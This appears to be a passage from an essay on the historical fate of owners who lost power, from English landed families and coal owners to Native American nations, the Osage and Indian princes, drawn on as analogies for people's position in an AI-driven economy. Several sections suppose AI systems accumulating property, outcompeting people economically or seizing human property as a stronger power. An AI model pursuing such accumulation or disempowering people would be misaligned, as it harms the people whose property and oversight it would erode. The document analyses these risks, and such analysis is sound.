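| Land for herds (million acres) | 55.7 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Wild horses and burros | 25,345 | 67,027 | 85,466 |

The area has shrunk by 47 percent, while the number of animals has more than tripled. Part of the increase may come from better counting, because the agency's older surveys missed 20 to 30 percent of the animals.

The agency denies taking land from the horses, arguing that the 1971 law never set aside a specific amount for them. *Myths and Facts* gives reasons for the loss of 22.2 million acres up to 2011. The agency had never managed 6.7 million of them. Another 7.5 million lay among private plots or lacked water that the agency controlled. It transferred 2.1 million to other agencies and dropped 1.6 million because of conflicts with other uses, such as protecting desert tortoises. Court decisions, spreading cities and fenced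 highways accounted for much of another 1.5 million. The advocacy group Wild Horse Education (2026) objects that the agency removed herds from dozens of areas because of existing land uses, not because it had found that the land could not support them.

The law also bars the agency from moving horses to public land where they did not live in 1971, so the agency cannot replace lost areas with new ones.

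Managers also set the maximum number of animals that may stay, currently 25,592, which is less than a third of the number now on the land. For comparison, ranchers' livestock ate enough forage on Bureau of Land Management land in 2014 to feed nearly 700,000 cattle for a year. Herds can double in about four years, so the agency rounds up animals and gives some of them birth control. Its *Program Data* page shows that it removed 16,140 animals in fiscal year 2024 and 7,853 in 2025. It offers removed animals for adoption or sale, and in May 2026 it was keeping 58,025 in corrals and pastures. Holding animals cost $101 million in 2024, about two-thirds of the program's spending.

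*Federal government thins the herds of wild horses in Colorado* (Sieg, 2026) reports on one of these roundups, which officials justified by saying the herds were using up natural resources. The agency had counted 814 horses in the area, where its maximum was 235. Some activists called such removals inhumane.

Wild horses have survived and multiplied without working because enough people wanted to protect them. They depend on that goodwill for their food, their freedom to roam and often their ability to breed. The 1971 law gave them protection but no property, so the government could convert the land they lived on to other uses without buying it from them. The human reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz propose would give people property of their own.

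## What industrial growth did to landowning families

Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of their countries' capital, which was mainly farmland. They lived on the rent and controlled the government. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, even in countries that changed peacefully. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that this history should worry anyone who expects people to live as the owners of an AI economy. Millidge thinks people could lose their dominance in the same way, even if they own everything when machine labor arrives.

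### How owners lose ground without losing their property

Part of Millidge's explanation is that the most valuable kind of property changed. Factories, canals and railways could earn more than farmland, and industrialists could keep building more of them, so people who started with little became richer than families with great estates. AI might likewise create new kinds of property that are soon worth more than everything people own today.

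In principle, an aristocrat could have kept up with industrial growth by investing in the whole economy, as people now try to do with index funds. But index funds buy shares in a list of established companies, and in an economic upheaval much of the growth comes from new ones. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and used the profits to expand, so outsiders had little chance to invest.

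Newcomers also keep some of the value that an owner's property makes possible. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge the tenant nearly all of the surplus. A landlord who leased a site to a factory builder knew much less about what it was worth. If the site added £1,000 a year to the builder's profits and the landlord charged only £100, the builder kept £900 a year and could put it into another factory. AI systems that traded on their own account could accumulate property the same way, even if people had owned all the capital at the start.

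Finally, owners may have little control over what they own. A company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders do, and someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to widen if AI systems run the companies, so people could lose control of the economy well before they lose ownership of it.

Small losses of share to newcomers compound. If the original owners keep a fraction k of their share in each round of growth, they hold kⁿ of the total after n rounds. Keeping 99 percent each time leaves them with about 37 percent after 100 rounds, and keeping 50 percent leaves them with less than 1 percent after seven. Faster growth shortens each round, so their share falls sooner.

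Millidge suspects that established owners capture less than half of the value that growth creates. But even if they captured only half of the new wealth, they would keep more than half of their previous share. Suppose total wealth doubles every round, newcomers take half of the increase, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they have. The original owners' share then falls by a quarter per round. After seven rounds they hold 13 percent of the total and are 17 times as rich as when they began.

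### Why land is harder to dilute

The dilution argument works best for reproducible capital. A family that owns 1 percent of a country's machines will own 0.01 percent after other people have made the total 100 times as large. A family that owns 1 percent of the land still owns 1 percent, however many factories other people build. Its rent as a fraction of national income is

family's share of the land × land's share of income

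New investment can lower only the second number, and only if producers can easily replace land. If they can't, the family falls behind only if it sells land or the government taxes or takes it.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight in English production had fallen by nearly half by 1860. If landowners' share of income fell as much, a family that kept 1 percent of the land would have lost nearly half its share of national income. That loss is large, but far smaller than the loss dilution can cause in seven rounds.

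English rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27 percent by 1910, according to figures cited in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008). An acre still earned more than twice as much in 1910 as in 1790. Adjusted for inflation, the rise to 1878 was smaller and the later fall sharper. Industrial growth probably helped landlords for most of this period, because a larger population needed more food.

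### Cheap grain, coal and city land

Rents fell as cheap grain arrived from overseas. Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its restrictions on grain imports, in 1846, and railways and steamships later made it much cheaper to bring wheat from the Americas. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024) report in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* that between 1871 and 1901 the price of wheat fell by 26 percent relative to products such as meat, milk and wool. The New World's share of Britain's wheat imports rose from 43 to 95 percent.

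Landlords' losses depended on where their land was. Using records from over 10,000 parishes, Heblich and colleagues estimate that by 1901 property values in places well suited to wheat had fallen by 24 percent relative to places poorly suited to it. In their model, which isolates the effect of cheap grain, rents fall by up to 10 percent in the wheat country of the east but rise by up to 10 percent in the wetter west, where farmers kept cattle and sheep and where some of the displaced workers moved.

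The amount of English farmland had not grown, but people could now buy bread made from American grain. A resource in fixed supply can therefore lose value when a substitute becomes available. In an automated economy, food grown without soil could similarly lower the value of farmland.

Other property did much better. *Shrinkage of Values of English Land*, an 1895 article in New Zealand's Tuapeka Times, summarized an official return comparing the values that English and Welsh authorities used for local taxes. The 1870 figures below come from subtracting the reported changes.

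| Property | 1870 (£ million) | About 1895 (£ million) | Change | Share of total, 1870 | Share, about 1895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 39.8 | 33.7 | −15.5% | 38% | 21% |
| Buildings | 55.4 | 103.0 | +86% | 53% | 64% |
| Railways | 4.9 | 13.9 | +185% | 5% | 9% |
| Mines, waterworks, canals and other | 5.0 | 10.9 | +118% | 5% | 7% |

The table exaggerates the decline of land because the value of a building includes the ground under it. The income tax figures that a minister gave Parliament have the same problem (Hansard, 1912). They list £36.8 million a year from "lands" and £196.2 million from houses, shops and factories, but some of the second figure was rent for city sites, which often belonged to the same families as the farms.

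The Grosvenor family, who became Dukes of Westminster, owned much of Mayfair in London. According to the Survey of London's *The Administration of the Estate 1785-1899* (1977), their yearly rent from Mayfair rose from about £80,000 in 1870 to £135,000 in 1891, while many farm landlords were cutting rents. Tenants also paid about £650,000 in one-off fees to renew their leases between 1874 and 1899.

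The Grosvenors waited a long time for this income because they had let building plots on 99-year leases in 1721. For a century, most of the gain from rising land values went to the leaseholders. The Survey of London records that the family's Mayfair rental rose from just over £8,000 in 1820 to nearly £20,000 in 1821, when the first leases ran out. The yearly ground rent on one house in Grosvenor Square rose from £13 under a 1792 lease to £460 under its 1855 replacement. Long leases could similarly delay the gains for people who leased land to AI companies.

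The Grosvenors also captured much more value than Millidge's landlord did from the factory site. They negotiated house by house, and often made tenants pay for new porches and balconies as a condition of renewal. It was easier to judge what a Mayfair address was worth to a rich tenant than what a site was worth to the inventor of a new machine.

Other landed families earned income from industry through coal. In Britain, landlords owned the coal and collected a royalty based on how much the mine produced, while in most countries the mine owners also owned the coal, according to the UK Data Service. British landlords could earn more as industry burned more coal, without investing in the mine.

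### Why landed families did not become industrialists

If rents were rising until 1878, landed families had money to invest in factories, but few did. Doepke and Zilibotti report that only 2.3 percent of the founders of large British industrial businesses between 1750 and 1850 came from the peerage and gentry. That was slightly above those groups' 1.4 percent share of the population but far below their share of wealth. Landowners made up 95 percent of the people who died between 1809 and 1858 leaving more than £1 million, but the landed elite made up only 7 percent of the millionaires who died between 1900 and 1939.

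Doepke and Zilibotti explain this with a model in which parents shape their children's patience and taste for leisure to suit the lives they expect them to lead. An artisan earns 1 unit in the first half of adult life and 2 in the second, so a future artisan benefits from patience. A laborer earns about 1.4 in each half and benefits less from it. Landowners also have a steady income, and they do not need to work for most of it, so they teach their children to enjoy leisure activities such as music and fox hunting.

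These differences hardly matter until people can invest in industry. In the simulation, industrial investment returns between 35 and 42 percent in each half of adult life, before subtracting wear on the equipment, and owners who work harder earn the higher returns. The artisans invest immediately, and their descendants soon overtake the landowners, who never invest even though their rents would cover it. Those descendants then inherit so much that they work less and acquire the landowners' tastes.

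The historical evidence fits this fairly well. Landowners bought few government bonds and little East India Company stock, so the difficulty of finding promising new factories cannot fully explain why they did not invest. Most Cambridge students came from landowning families, and many were younger sons who would not inherit the estate. Yet a study of graduates' careers found that none who graduated between 1752 and 1849 went into banking or business.

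But nobody measured how patient eighteenth-century landowners were. Doepke and Zilibotti acknowledge that a social rule against gentlemen going into trade would have produced much the same behavior. They reject lack of skills as an explanation, because 22 percent of the industrialists were the sons of farmers, who had no industrial experience either.

Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people will be less patient than AI systems and will sell their land to them. If the model is right, several generations of living on rent could make people even less patient.

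Many large English estates were entailed, which meant that by law the current holder received the income for life but could not sell or divide the land. This made the estates nearly inalienable, but families could still borrow against them. In 1847 one observer claimed that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. According to the accounts Doepke and Zilibotti cite, most of this borrowing was to pay for consumption and family obligations rather than improvements.

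Debt made the later fall in rents much more damaging. Suppose an estate collects £100 in rent and owes £50 in interest. If rent falls by 27 percent while interest stays the same, the family's income drops by more than half, from £50 to £23. By the time rents fell, reforms had made land easier to sell, and many indebted families sold. A ban on selling land would therefore protect future generations only if it also limited borrowing against the land or its income.

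### Death duties and the sale of estates

The largest land sales came after the First World War. Nairn's *Landed England* cites an estimate by the historian F. M. L. Thompson that as much as a quarter of England changed hands within a few years. The London Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* attributes the financial collapse of many landed families to cheap food imports and rising taxes. Death duties, a tax on the property a person left at death, eventually reached 65 percent. A family that paid this rate would need its remaining property to grow by about 3.5 percent a year for 30 years to recover its original wealth.

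City landowners gave up land too. The Grosvenors sold their property in Pimlico, London, in the early 1950s, according to Grosvenor's *Our history*. Who Owns England's *Who owns central London* (2017) gives the acreage of four family estates over time.

| Estate | 1925 (acres) | 1986 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosvenor | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Howard de Walden | 292 | 110 | 92 |
| Portman | 270 | 110 | 110 |
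| Cadogan | 200 | about 90 | 93 |

The four families together lost about half their London land, nearly all of it before 1986, but they still own almost 600 acres of one of the world's most expensive cities. Sheppard's *The Grosvenor Estate, 1677-1977* dates the Grosvenors' estate to 1677. All four families have done far better than one would expect from dilution alone.

### The nationalization of coal royalties

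Coal owners lost their property altogether. Parliament first taxed it through a new 5 percent duty on the rental value of rights to work minerals (Moffet, 1910). The *Coal Act 1938* then transferred the coal itself to the state for £66.45 million. The finance minister, Sir John Simon, called the plan the greatest compulsory expropriation of private property Parliament had ever been asked to approve (United Press Association, *Unification of Royalties*).

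The owners received cash, but probably not enough to replace their income safely. The royalties had brought in just under £4.25 million a year after costs and before income tax, according to Hansard (1942). To earn that much from the compensation, the owners would have needed a return of 6.4 percent a year. At 3 percent, they would have received about £2 million, less than half. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because the compensation could have kept earning interest after the coal ran out.

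The payments were very unequal. According to a 1945 newspaper report reprinted in the World Socialist Movement's *The nationalisation of mining royalties*, four owners received more than £1 million each and over 11,000 received less than £1,000. The large owners had thousands of small owners on their side but still lost their royalties to nationalisation.

By then landowners had lost much of their influence over the government that taxed them. Members of the nobility and gentry held 394 of the 652 seats in the House of Commons in 1880, but the landed interest held barely a tenth between the world wars, according to The New York Review of Books. Falling rents were part of the reason, but Parliament had also given many more people the vote. A government that no longer depends on landowners can easily tax land, because its owners cannot move it abroad.

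### Living better with less power

Millidge suggests that early investors could become much richer even as their share of the economy approached zero, and that almost everyone might live in greater abundance than today. Millidge compares this with what happened to the aristocrats' descendants. A moderately rich person with a country house now has better medicine and easier travel than a powerful lord had a few centuries ago, though far less power. People might also keep political control for some time after losing their economic lead, and use it to share the gains with those who own little.

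To keep control for longer, Millidge would prevent AI systems from becoming independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, but would still allow limited AI tools that carry out people's instructions. This would stop AI systems from accumulating property, though a few people could still accumulate most of it.

The aristocrats also had ways to recover that people might lack once AI labor is abundant. Many married into industrial families and gained a share of the new wealth. Families that had sold their estates could still send their children out to work, an option that AI labor could take away. English laborers, who had owned no land, eventually grew richer because industry needed their work.

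## What happened to owners who faced a stronger power

Britain's landed families lost much of their property to a Parliament they had once dominated, and received cash for their coal. Other owners have faced a stronger people whose laws they had no part in making. Some lost nearly everything, and others kept their estates for generations. One small nation kept an oil field while outsiders robbed and murdered its members for the oil income.

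### How Indigenous nations lost most of the United States

Indigenous nations once had a recorded presence on about 7 million square kilometers of what is now the contiguous United States. Today they have recognized land on about 427,000 square kilometers, 94 percent less, according to *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021). Of the tribes in the historical records, 42 percent have no recognized land. The rest hold an average of 2.6 percent of their former area, with a median of 0.4 percent. Their present land gets nearly a quarter less rain than their former land and is 19 percent less likely to lie over oil and gas.

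The historical figures are rough. The study counts a whole county as a tribe's land if the tribe had any documented presence there, which overstates the original holdings, but gaps in the records understate them. The present-day total includes large areas of Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land. The loss would still be severe after any plausible correction.

Much of Native Americans' land changed hands through sales and treaties. Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) argues that neither coercion nor consent alone explains what happened. According to Eric Foner's 2006 review in the London Review of Books, Banner thinks early English settlers bought land because they were too weak to seize it and were competing with the French for Indigenous allies. The sellers gained manufactured goods and alliances, and epidemics had left many nations with more land than they could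 use.

By 1790 the new U.S. federal government had likewise concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it, according to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022). The country had little money and no standing army, and Indigenous fighters could shoot arrows faster and more accurately than soldiers could fire guns. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few trespassers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the trespassers' settlements were worth. A 1790 law made the federal government the only legal buyer, so sellers could not invite competing bids.

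The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues find that even a thin settler population in a neighboring county made an Indigenous nation more likely to give up land within the decade. The language of the agreements shifted from words like "friendship" and "peace" to "relinquish" and "reservation," although more demand for land should have brought the sellers better terms if their property rights had been secure. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Indigenous nations, and from then on the government could take land by statute or presidential order.

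A signed treaty did not always protect owners. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California signed treaties in which they agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost all of the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reservations contained minerals, and that the whole US Army could not have kept miners out.

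Indigenous nations did better where fewer people wanted their land. Officials urged Indigenous communities in Michigan to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think these communities were able to stay because settlers wanted Michigan's land less than Georgia's.

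Foner objects that Banner plays down conquest. For example, the treaty that transferred most of Ohio and Indiana followed an American military victory in 1794. But the two accounts are compatible if the price of land depended on power. Native nations that could fight or find a European ally were paid for their land, and they were paid less as they lost those options.

### The Cherokee removal

The Cherokee had done most of what American officials asked of them. Jefferson wanted Indigenous nations to take up modern farming so they would need less land and could give up the rest. By the 1830s the Cherokee grew more food than they needed and had a government modeled partly on that of the United States. Some, like their white neighbors, owned slaves.

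The Cherokee also used American courts. In 1831 the Supreme Court called them a "domestic dependent nation," so they could not sue Georgia as a foreign state. A year later it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But prospectors had found gold there, Georgia wanted the land, and President Andrew Jackson supported removal. In 1835 the United States signed a treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to speak for the nation. The army then marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

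In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues that the removal was a mistake even for the takers, because it gave other nations good reason to distrust American promises and so made later wars worse. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to police its own settlers.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi describes Jefferson's alternative as a semi-coerced sale that might have left nations with about a tenth of their land. The host, Daniel Filan, replies that property rights are hard to restore once broken, and that nobody could police Jackson.

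The evidence that removal hurt the United States is mixed. The war to remove the Seminole, another southeastern nation, killed about 1,500 American soldiers between 1835 and 1842. But the United States kept acquiring land for decades, on increasingly harsh terms. Settlers got farms and gold, while taxpayers funded the wars and soldiers died in them. A policy can therefore be bad for the stronger side as a whole and still go ahead because the people pushing for it expect to gain.

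### The Dawes Act and the right to sell

By the early 1880s, little remained of the military balance that had once made buying Native American land cheaper than taking it by force. *The Age of Dispossession*, an online history chapter, quotes Hiram Price, the commissioner of Indian affairs: "We are fifty millions, and they are only one-fourth of one million."

The Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into private plots. A head of household received 160 acres and a single adult 80, and the government could open the remaining land to outsiders. On a reservation with 500,000 acres and 1,000 families, the families would get 160,000 acres and the other 340,000 would count as surplus. Reformers hoped private property would help Indigenous people join American society, while land speculators and local politicians wanted the land.

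The reformers worried that new owners would sell too cheaply, so the act put each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it. A 1906 law then let officials end the trust early for owners they judged "competent." Many of these owners sold, partly because they could not get credit to farm. Officials were quickest to divide reservations with a lot of prime farmland, and much of that land passed to non-Native owners, according to the agricultural economics magazine *Choices*.

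By 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy, Indigenous people had lost 86 million acres, two-thirds of what they had held in 1887. Nearly two-thirds of them had no land or too little to live on. These figures come from *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2024), which also estimates how many people the policy killed.

Among women of the same age and tribe, those who received plots at a younger age had lived under the policy longer, and more of their children had died. The difference implies that the policy raised child mortality by a little less than 20 percent. Miller and colleagues also measured how much each age group shrank between the 1900 and 1910 censuses, comparing tribes whose land the government divided during that decade with tribes whose land it did not. By this measure, deaths among people under about 25 rose by roughly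 a third. The policy was also meant to make Indigenous people give up their ways of life, so the loss of land may not explain all of the increase.

*American Indian Wealth in the Early Twentieth Century* (Feir, Jones and Redish, 2024) finds that average Indigenous wealth in 1912 was high compared with that of other groups. Marginal Revolution's *The decline in Native American wealth* (2024) quotes figures showing that wealth per person ranged from $90 in the poorest administrative district to over $600,000 in the richest, in 2019 dollars, and that the average fell by nearly half by 1927.

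Even people who kept their land often got little from it. *General Economic Conditions*, a chapter of the 1928 Meriam Report, describes families on almost every reservation who lived in poverty despite owning property. Much of their land was dry or mountainous, was good mainly for grazing, and could be sold only in very large tracts.

When the policy ended in 1934, plots still in trust stayed there indefinitely, while owners of plots already released could sell them freely. Neighboring plots therefore still have different rules. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) uses satellite images to compare plots within two-mile squares, where land quality is similar. The researchers find that plots the owner can sell are 13 percent more likely to have buildings or other development and have 35 percent more land under crops. They estimate very roughly that the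 right to sell adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

One reason is that a bank will not lend against land it can't take if the borrower defaults. Another is that heirs to a trust plot have to share it, while heirs to an ordinary farm can sell it and split the money, or one can borrow to buy out the rest. If every owner of a trust plot leaves a share to three children, the plot has 27 owners after three generations. The average trust plot now has 13 owners. In 1987 one 40-acre plot had 439, and a third of them received less than five cents a year in rent.

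These results show a real drawback of banning sales, as Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal for scarce resources might do. But the satellite images show how people use the land, not who owns it. A plot that an Indigenous family lost in 1915 may be a productive farm today without giving that family any income. *Transforming Property*, a California Law Review article, warns that proposals to make trust land freely sellable sound much like the policies that caused the earlier losses.

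In 1974, land that tribes owned in common was about as undeveloped as trust plots, but it developed faster between then and 2012. Dippel and colleagues think either full private ownership or a return to tribal ownership would be better than leaving plots in trust, and that each tribe should choose between them.

### The Osage oil field

The Osage kept their most valuable property in common. In the early 1870s, after giving up their land in Kansas, they bought a reservation of about 1.5 million acres in what is now northern Oklahoma. The Dawes Act exempted the reservation, which gave the Osage time to negotiate their own terms.

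Under a 1906 law, the 2,229 people on the tribal roll divided the surface into private holdings of about 650 acres each. The oil, gas and other minerals underneath stayed with the tribe, in a trust run by the federal government. Each person on the roll received a headright, an equal share of the mineral income. Owners generally could not sell their headrights, but they could leave them to their heirs.

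Oil companies bid for leases and paid a royalty on what they pumped. In 1923 the tribe took in over $30 million. That came to roughly $13,000 per headright, about ten times an American factory worker's annual earnings, so a family with five headrights received around $65,000.

Other owners of Oklahoma oil land had no such common fund. *Black Gold* (Villarreal, 2025) studies the Creek Freedmen, Black landholders descended from enslaved people, who received individual plots. When drillers struck oil, the windfall went to the owner of that plot, whereas every Osage headright paid the same amount wherever the wells were.

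Federal officials classed many Osage, mainly those with at least half Osage ancestry, as incompetent to manage their income. A 1921 law limited most of these adults to $4,000 of that income a year, and county courts appointed guardians to oversee their spending. The guardians were usually white lawyers and businessmen from nearby towns. Some overcharged their wards in shops they owned, took payments from other merchants, or stole. David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) cites a government estimate that guardians took at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts before 1925.

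Because outsiders could inherit headrights, they could profit by marrying into an Osage family and outliving its members. The best-known case is Mollie Burkhart's. Her husband, Ernest, was the nephew of a powerful rancher, William Hale. Between 1921 and 1923, one of her sisters was shot, another died when a bomb destroyed her house, and her mother died of suspected poisoning. Each death moved more of the family's headrights toward Mollie and therefore toward her husband.

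Local officials did little, so the tribal council asked the federal government for help. Undercover agents from what later became the FBI built a case, and Ernest Burkhart pleaded guilty in 1926. A jury convicted Hale in 1929 of arranging the murder of another Osage man, whose life he had insured for $25,000. The official count is about two dozen killings, but Grann presents evidence of many more, most of which were never prosecuted.

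In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting the headrights of anyone with at least half Osage ancestry. Congress made the mineral trust permanent in 1978, and it still pays headright holders, although about a quarter of the headrights now belong to outsiders, including churches and universities. In 2011 the federal government paid $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the trust. Individuals could sell their surface land once officials lifted the restrictions, and most of it passed out of Osage ownership.

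The Osage probably kept the oil field because the tribe owned it as a whole. Nobody could acquire it by tricking one family at a time, and taking it from the tribe would have required an act of Congress. Oil companies had little reason to seek one because they could get the oil by leasing. Common ownership did not protect individual Osage once they received the income. Their money was much easier to take, and the same federal supervision that kept the oil field intact helped put that money in the hands of guardians.

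### Tasmania and the Indian princes

Several thousand people lived in Tasmania, an island south of mainland Australia, when the British settled there in 1803. Rising seas had cut their ancestors off from the mainland about 12,000 years earlier. The settlers wanted grassland for sheep and got their labor from convicts. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in scattered fighting during the 1820s. By the mid-1830s, the colonial government had moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. Only 47 were alive when the government closed the settlement there in 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

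Assadi regards this as the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the takers' interest, and attributes it to a huge gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority the British could have negotiated with. The second explanation is doubtful, because George Augustus Robinson, a colonial agent, spent years talking with Tasmanian bands and persuaded most of the survivors to leave. The British could negotiate when they wanted to, but the Tasmanians could not make them keep a promise.

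India's princes did far better. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 of them still governed about two-fifths of the country's area. The British controlled the princes' defense and foreign relations. Until the 1850s they also annexed several states, in some cases because the ruler had died without a natural heir. But many princes sided with the British during the rebellion of 1857, and the British then promised to take no more of their territory. Because the princes kept order and supplied troops, it was easier for the British to keep them than to replace them.

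The princes lost their states to independent India, which absorbed nearly all the states by agreement but sent its army into Hyderabad in 1948. The new constitution guaranteed the former rulers yearly payments, but Parliament abolished the payments in 1971. Like Britain's coal owners, the princes had lost their social position and depended on a promise from a government accountable to other people.

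Assadi cites the princes as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. In the podcast, Assadi adds that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the Mongols dropped a plan to turn northern China into pasture when an adviser pointed out that they could tax its farmers instead. But owners can keep their title to property and still lose most of the income from it. In 1793 the British recognized Bengal's landlords as owners but demanded about nine-tenths of the rent the landlords were then collecting as tax. The tax was fixed in money, so landlords kept more as rents rose, but many had already lost their estates for unpaid taxes.

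### Whether it matters what the stronger side wants

The table compares the main cases.

| Owners | What they held | Gap in power | Shared legal system | What the stronger side wanted | What the owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, 1830s | Farms and gold-bearing land | Large | Partly | Land | None of their main territory in the East; new land in the West |
| Tribes under the Dawes Act, 1887–1934 | About 130 million acres | Very large | Yes, on American terms | Land | About a third |
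| Osage, from 1906 | An oil field and the land above it | Very large | Yes | Oil income and land | The oil field, most headrights, little of the surface |
| Tasmanians, 1803–1847 | A whole island | Extreme | No | Sheep pasture | Almost nothing |
| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | Two-fifths of India | Large | Treaties | Order, troops and allies | Their states, but not full independence |

The owners who lost the most land faced people who wanted it and had little use for its inhabitants. Foner similarly writes in the London Review of Books that the English were less interested than the Spanish or French in Indigenous people's labor or trade, and displaced them more thoroughly. The Mongols in China also fit this pattern, since they let farmers live so they could tax them.

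But the pattern has exceptions. The Osage kept their oil field even though the oil companies did not need Osage workers. The Cherokee were productive farmers but lost their land anyway, because settlers wanted to farm it themselves. The owners' power also explains much of what their usefulness seems to explain. American officials had little use for Indigenous labor in either 1790 or 1870, but they were much more willing to pay for land in 1790 because they feared a war.

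Being useful to a stronger power can also be dangerous, and Filan pointed out that conquerors have often enslaved the people they defeated. Assadi replied that even the Romans did not usually enslave a majority or take most of the land. Still, a conqueror who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and in place, but not to let them keep what they earn.

A shared legal system, which Assadi considers an important protection, also had mixed effects. It gave the Osage a trust that outsiders could not easily break up, and it eventually brought a murder case to trial, but it also gave guardians legal control of Osage money. The Cherokee won their case in the US Supreme Court and were still forced to leave their land.

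Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because several occur together. The Tasmanians faced the widest gap in power, shared no legal system with the settlers, and lived on land the settlers wanted for sheep. Any of these might explain their fate.

The choice of cases can bias the answer, since people tend to pick Tasmania to warn about AI and Hyderabad to reassure. Surviving dynasties are also easier to study because they leave archives and descendants, while groups that lost everything may leave almost no record. The answer also depends on who is counted. Most of India's few hundred princes kept their palaces, but hundreds of millions of Indians lived under British rule. It also depends on when the outcome is judged, since Hyderabad looked secure in 1946 but India annexed it two years later. A better test would list every encounter between unequal powers in some region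 and period before looking at how each one ended.

### How the AI case differs

People would start from a stronger position than any of these owners. They already control the courts and armies, own the AI systems, and can shape how those systems behave, and no epidemic has halved their numbers. Assadi thinks AI systems are most likely to take human property if they suddenly appear as a separate and extremely powerful society. The danger would be smaller if many kinds of AI system joined the economy gradually and worked alongside people under the same property law. This is part of a broader argument that AI systems would have their own reasons to respect property.

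Filan asked whether the gap between people and AI systems might eventually become as wide as the one in Tasmania. Assadi accepted that it might, but expected people and AI systems to have shared a property system for a long time by then. The Cherokee had decades of treaties, trade and lawsuits with the United States before their removal, so a long shared history may not be enough to protect the weaker side.

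People would be worse off than the princes in another respect. The British needed someone to keep order and supply soldiers, and the Mongols needed farmers to tax. Once machine labor is abundant, people who live on rent would have little to offer except the land and energy they own. A stronger power that wanted that property would have no reason to keep the owners in place unless it cared about them or feared the consequences of taking it.

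The stronger power might also be other people. The Osage lost money to neighbors who used guardianships, marriages and county courts to get it, without having to challenge the tribe's title to the oil. If AI systems made financial decisions too complicated for most people to follow, a court could declare ordinary owners unfit to manage their income and appoint someone else to do it.

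## How oil states, public funds and land taxes share resource income

Most people own too little land or stock to live on, so any resource income they receive would probably have to come through a government. The government could tax landowners and divide the money, or own the oil and minerals itself. Either way, people would depend on it to keep paying after it no longer needed their work or their income tax.

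### Why governments might stop looking after people

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine argues that governments treat people well partly because of the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and partly because economic growth made welfare affordable. But governments also had a selfish reason. An industrial country needs skilled workers and inventive companies, so countries that educated their people and gave them some freedom became stronger than those that did not.

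Machine labor would remove this last reason. Workers could no longer stop the economy by striking, and a government with automated weapons would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Laine thinks a rich enough government could still feed everyone, but only out of benevolence. By Laine's count, only 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, where they could at least vote for that support.

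*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about taxes, police and courts. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. If citizens live on government payments instead, the government can pressure them by threatening to cut the payments. Sharing out the income from AI could therefore solve an economic problem but give governments more power over citizens. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also explores how AI could break democratic institutions, but treats this as an unlikely though very bad outcome.

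One reason for doubt is that rich countries already support many people whose work they do not need, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute (Trammell and Ho, 2026, *Controlling the capital after AGI*). The paper compares this arrangement to tax collection, where each taxpayer helps pay for the courts that make everyone else pay, so nobody gains by cheating. But pensioners are an imperfect test, because they vote and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. No country has yet supported a whole population whose work had lost its value.

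### What oil does to democracy

The closest existing cases are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other resources. The Belfer Center defines this income as coming from abroad, taking little work to produce and going mostly to the government. Revenue from taxes on AI companies might come from inside the country, but it would require just as little work from citizens.

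In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross used data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997 and found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Resonans' *How Democracy Slips on Oil* summarizes Ross's three explanations. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends money. Governments also use oil money to buy support through jobs and benefits, and to pay for the security forces that put down protests.

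Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. They argued that comparing countries with each other is misleading because oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. Some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

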